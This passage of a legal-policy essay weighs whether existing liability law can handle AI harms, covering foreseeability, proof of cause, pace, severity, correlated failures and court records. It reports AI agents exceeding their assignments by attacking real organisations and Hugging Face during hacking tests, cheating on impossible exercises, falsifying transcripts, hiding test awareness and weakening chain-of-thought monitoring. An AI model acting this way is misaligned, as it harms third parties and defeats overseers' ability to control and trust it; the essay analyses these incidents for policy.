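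A speaker's motive matters more when the audience can't check the claim. Anyone can assess the comparison between AI training and reading, but outsiders can't examine an unreleased model that a company calls dangerous or safe. If the company has a record of convenient claims, that is a reason to demand independent testing before believing either description.

Courts enforce consistency only within narrow limits. Under a rule called judicial estoppel, a party that wins a case by taking one position generally can't take the opposite position in a later case. In 2001 the Supreme Court used the rule to stop New Hampshire from claiming a harbour on its border with Maine, because the state had accepted a different boundary in a 1970s lawsuit. A developer that persuades a judge that its chatbot is a service may therefore have trouble calling it a product in a later case. The rule doesn't apply to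 lobbying, so the same developer can still tell Congress that its chatbot is unprecedented.

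## Which facts would settle the question?

Judicial estoppel can stop a company from changing its description of AI between lawsuits, but legislators still need evidence to decide which description is accurate. Researchers can measure, at least roughly, whether developers can foresee failures, whether anyone can prove what caused them, how fast the technology changes, how much harm it could do, whether failures affect many people at once, and how well existing law has worked so far.

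### Can developers foresee how their systems fail?

Negligence requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, so existing law can handle AI accidents if they are mostly of kinds developers already know about. If models kept causing kinds of harm that nobody had imagined, victims would lose their negligence suits, and the case for strict liability or limits on testing would be stronger.

The best-documented accident is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to find out what the company's agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July to test their hacking skills. Mistakes in the test made some exercises impossible, and agents stuck on these looked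 for ways to cheat. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 ended up exchanging messages. Roughly 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring program worked. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

The investigators relied on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of some 1,300 very long transcripts. They also admit that, while drafting the report, they considered whether it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. But OpenAI has confirmed the main event. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves, but anyone testing hacking agents should expect that one might break into the wrong computer.

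Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July, after checking 141,006 test runs. It found a fourth in August, and a search of about 481 million transcripts revealed no others as serious. In all four, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise built by the same outside company. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real organisations.

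At first Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had written that it thought the targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers found that the models tended to dismiss good evidence that the targets were real and would risk doing harm to finish a task.

The September assessment contains evidence for both sides. Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of behaviour this serious, and the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs about whether the targets were real. But Anthropic also says these kinds of failure were not new, since it had published milder examples. A claimant could use those publications to show that the company knew about the risk. That possibility gives companies a reason to publish less, unless the law requires all of them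 to report.

Some security specialists see ordinary engineering failures here. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the OpenAI case was mainly about containment and that decades-old security basics still decide the outcome. The companies' own statements partly support this. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that system wasn't running then, as Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable*. If OpenAI could have run it in July, the failure to do so would be strong evidence of carelessness.

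*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026, written with Nobel Suhendra) also rejects the idea of rogue AI, for a more philosophical reason. It argues that models extend whatever plan they are following and can't step back when events make that plan absurd. If so, developers should expect trouble whenever a task is impossible or the instructions don't match reality.

The engineering explanation accounts for how the models reached real targets, but not for why they attacked them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. Customers also connect agents to the internet on purpose, so isolation can't be the main protection once a model is on sale. Negligence law can probably cover the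 incidents of 2026, because the kind of harm was familiar. The evidence gives less support for relying on developers' own tests to prevent the next incident.

### Can anyone prove the cause afterwards?

Existing law is enough if investigators can show from the records that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's mistake. If they can't, legislators have a reason to impose strict liability or to let courts presume that the mistake caused the harm, as the EU is about to do in some product cases.

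Conventional software sets a high standard for explaining failures. Eighteen days after its faulty update crashed millions of computers in July 2024, CrowdStrike published the cause: one part of its program expected 21 values, and another supplied only 20. Nobody can yet trace a trained model's behaviour to its source in this way. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the Anthropic team studying the inner workings of models used to aim to understand them fully. The team has now moved towards research that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because the company increasingly needs to investigate incidents.

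Investigators often depend on the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and this evidence is getting worse. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let AISI catch bad behaviour in frontier models and found that many are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), an OpenAI study, likewise concludes that written reasoning will become a poorer guide as models become more intelligent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

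Written reasoning can also mislead. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. One kind of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the company's worst incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. METR could not question the main model in the Hugging Face attack; OpenAI said the model was unavailable even to its own researchers.

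But a court may need less than a full explanation. Anthropic's researchers restarted Claude Opus 4.7 from points partway through its attack and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model then went ahead much less often. This is close to the legal test, because the researchers changed one fact and checked whether the outcome changed.

The result is a probability, which civil courts are used to handling. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If a claimant could show that Anthropic could have trained Mythos 5 as safely as the newer models, then safer training would have prevented 50 of every 80 harmful runs. That is 62.5%, above the 50% that civil courts usually require. A real claimant would also have to show that the better methods existed at the time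 and that the simulation resembled the real event. Even Anthropic, with full access to its training data, could not find a single root cause of the model's biased reasoning.

New tools may make such investigations easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one copy of a model to put its internal activity into words and another to reconstruct the activity from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the original information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model recognised a test but did not mention it. Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and a judge would have reason to be at least as cautious.

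In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the findings. Courts can already penalise a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit, but they can't recover evidence that the company never recorded. The present findings support a duty to keep logs and preserve the model involved in a serious incident. They give less support to strict liability for every AI system, because investigators could identify some decisive mistakes, such as the open internet connection, without understanding the model.

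### Does AI change too fast for legislators?

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

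At that pace, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, which is roughly how long California's SB 53 took from introduction to taking effect. It grows 32-fold in 18 months, the delay before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the main duties for high-risk systems will start to apply more than six and a half years later.

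These multiples exaggerate the problem for most areas of law. The time horizon describes tasks whose answers a computer can check, and a 50% success rate is too low to be useful for many jobs. Models do worse when success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the tests useful.

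Adoption has been fast among individuals and slower among companies. A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of working-age American adults used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. They estimate that only about 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its first one. But the US Census Bureau found that about 9% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025, up from under 4% in late 2023. The 2025 figures are more than a year old, and adoption has continued since.

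For harms that grow with use, adoption is the better guide to how long legislators have, but a model that can hack can do harm with only one user. In April 2026 a model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December two models had passed the institute's hardest test. Legislatures rarely pass a law in eight months, and bringing one into force takes longer.

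This pace is a reason to prefer general standards, and rules that an agency can update, over fixed definitions such as compute thresholds. It isn't a reason to wait, because the technology keeps advancing during a delay.

### Could a company or its insurer pay for the worst harm?

The judgment-proof problem arises only if the worst plausible accident would cost more than a developer and its insurers could pay. In that case, a legislature has a reason to require precautions in advance. Otherwise, existing law can provide the right incentive.

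The clearest new evidence about severity concerns hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of the network without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

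The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company would be harder to attack with the public version. Even so, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

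Test results like these don't show how much an attack would cost. NotPetya, a 2017 attack that the United States and Britain attributed to the Russian military, caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide, by an American government estimate. The most valuable AI developers could probably pay that, but a small company that released a similar model could not. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London described a hypothetical attack on payment systems that would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, which no developer could pay. AISI's results suggest that AI makes large attacks easier to attempt, but whether one could do that much damage also depends on defences, backups and how quickly banks recover.

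Insurers have a financial reason to estimate such losses carefully, and many have become cautious. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to business liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of policy. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Among the insurers that do cover AI, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and specialist start-ups began selling liability cover in 2025.

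Insurers avoid risks that they can't price, and AI has produced few claims from which to calculate a premium, so an exclusion doesn't prove that the potential losses are enormous. Insurers may cover AI again when they have more data, as they did with many earlier technologies. But for now, anyone who proposes to rely on liability insurance has to explain where a developer would buy several billion dollars of it.

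Even a policy without an AI exclusion may not pay promptly. After the NotPetya cyberattack, several insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck because their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the last insurers settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

Governments have dealt with uninsurable risks before without treating the technology as exceptional. When insurers began excluding terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required them to offer cover and agreed to share the largest losses. A similar scheme for AI would be new law but follow an ordinary pattern. It would also need safety conditions, because a developer with a government guarantee has less reason to be careful.

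### Does one fault reach many people at once?

An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could pay for a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. He thought they could not afford thousands of losses caused at once by an AI provider's mistake.

Suppose 10,000 companies use the same AI agent, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of it. Losses average $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the yearly total will almost always be between $70 million and $130 million, so an insurer with $130 million can cover the losses nearly every year. If a single fault causes all the failures, the total will be zero in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs about 77 times as much money to cover the bad year.

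Scattered errors would favour existing law, since courts and insurers routinely deal with individual accidents. If the errors came from a common fault, that would favour duties to release updates gradually and keep a way to withdraw them.

Ordinary software already has faults that many computers share. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Parametrix, a company that insures against outages, estimated the direct loss to large American companies at $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover 10% to 20%. Delta Air Lines put its loss at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, whose contract limited what customers could claim. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta's claim of gross negligence proceed.

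AI models can fail in a similar way. In April 2025, when several hundred million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company's routine tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The correction was easier than CrowdStrike's because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and did not have to repair anyone else's, but it could not reverse what users had already done on bad advice.

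AI failures may also be correlated across suppliers, which CrowdStrike's failure was not. The faulty file didn't affect hospitals that used a different security program. Rival AI models, however, can share a mistake, as when 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed the same question on spatial reasoning. Buying from two AI suppliers may therefore provide less protection than buying two security programs. But a model's answer depends on the question and partly on chance, so a fault in the weights may show up in only a small share of conversations.

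The evidence supports rules about common faults, but few of those rules need to mention AI. Since January 2025, for example, an EU law has let financial regulators supervise technology companies that many banks depend on. Regulators published the first list of critical suppliers that November, and it included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They could supervise an AI company under the same law if enough banks came to rely on it.

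### How well has existing law performed?

New liability rules are unnecessary if people with valid claims recover their losses within a reasonable time, but the case for change is stronger if those claims mostly fail or take so long that the defendant has disappeared. The evidence from the best-known disputes is mixed.

| Dispute | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | About 15 months from the chat to the ruling | The customer won about C$800 |
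| Mark Walters's defamation suit against OpenAI | About 2 years | OpenAI won |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | About 15 months | Settlement, with no verdict |
| Fatal Tesla Autopilot crash in Florida | More than 6 years from the crash | A jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla |
| Thomson Reuters against ROSS | More than 6 years | Thomson Reuters won on fair use, long after ROSS had closed |
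| *Mobley v. Workday* | Nearly 4 years so far | No ruling on whether the software discriminates |

Regulators have sometimes acted much faster, as when California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the San Francisco crash. The recalls of AI-enabled medical devices are evidence that someone was detecting faults, but also that some devices had reached patients too early.

Counts of lawsuits leave out people who were harmed by AI but never sued, so nobody can calculate what share of valid claims succeed. A low number of successful suits could mean that AI rarely injures anyone or that injuries are too hard to prove. To tell which, researchers would need a count of injuries from another source, such as mandatory incident reports or a review of hospital records.

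The Harvard Medical Practice Study examined New York hospital records from 1984 and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligent care had filed a claim. If people harmed by AI filed claims as rarely, that would be a reason to improve the law, but it wouldn't show that AI was a special case.

### The findings together

| What to measure | Rule it affects | Favours existing law | Favours new rules | Evidence in December 2026 |
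|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Negligence and warnings | Failures are of known kinds | Failures are of kinds nobody imagined | Known kinds, but tests before release missed how serious they could be |
| Explainability | Proof of cause | Records lead to a human mistake | Nobody can reconstruct the cause | Investigators can find setup errors but rarely training errors, and written reasoning is becoming less useful |
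| Speed | Statutes with fixed definitions | Use spreads slowly enough for courts to adapt | Dangerous abilities arrive before a law can | Abilities are growing very fast, and companies adopt them more slowly |
| Severity | Liability as a deterrent | Companies and insurers can pay | The worst loss exceeds what they can pay | Hacking ability has jumped, insurers are cautious, and nobody knows the worst loss |
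| Correlation | Insurance and duties about updates | Errors are scattered | One fault harms many people together | Common faults occur, as they do in ordinary software |
| Legal record | Liability and enforcement generally | Valid claims succeed in reasonable time | Victims lose or wait for years | Some wins, long waits and no count of people who never sued |

The same finding can favour existing law in one field and new rules in another. An AI system's opacity makes little difference when a family sues over a missing age check, but it may prevent a lender from giving the true reason for refusing a loan. Whether harm was foreseeable decides many negligence cases but matters much less where liability is strict. The severity of possible harm is a much greater concern when an agent can attack a bank than in a dispute over a bereavement fare.

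Findings about a single system can also support different conclusions. If a hospital's chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, this kind of harm is easy to foresee, and the hospital is probably rich enough to pay. The patient may still lose her case because she can't show that training the chatbot better would have changed its answer. An evidence rule that made this easier to prove would help her, but mandatory insurance for catastrophes would not.

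### What measurements can't decide

Someone has to bear the burden of proof while the evidence is incomplete. The maker of a new drug must show that it is safe and effective before selling it. The maker of a new toaster can usually sell it without prior approval, and an injured customer has to prove a defect. If nobody knows whether an AI model is dangerous, the rule for drugs would keep it off the market and the rule for toasters would allow its sale.

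Better evidence narrows this disagreement without ending it. Suppose experts agree that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A regulator minimising expected losses should block it if that chance exceeds *B*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is the loss from blocking a safe model and *H* is the loss from releasing a dangerous one. A regulator who considers *H* nine times as bad as *B* has a threshold of 10% and will block the model, while one who considers *H* only twice as bad has a threshold of about 33% and will release it.

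The difference between *B* and *H* depends partly on facts, such as how many patients the model would help. But people also disagree about how to compare the losses. Suppose a model would save 100 patients a year, but agents built on it would cause accidents that killed 10 people who had never used it. A legislator who counts every life equally and cares only about the total will allow the model. Another may think a company has no right to impose deaths on bystanders to benefit its customers, and insist on safer agents first, even if some patients die during the delay.

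Both sides could accept METR's figures, AISI's tests and every court record, and still vote differently. The legal system has long contained both views on whether safety rules should weigh costs against benefits. Cost-benefit analysis guides many American safety regulations, but Congress has sometimes ruled it out. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, because the Clean Air Act requires it to protect public health.
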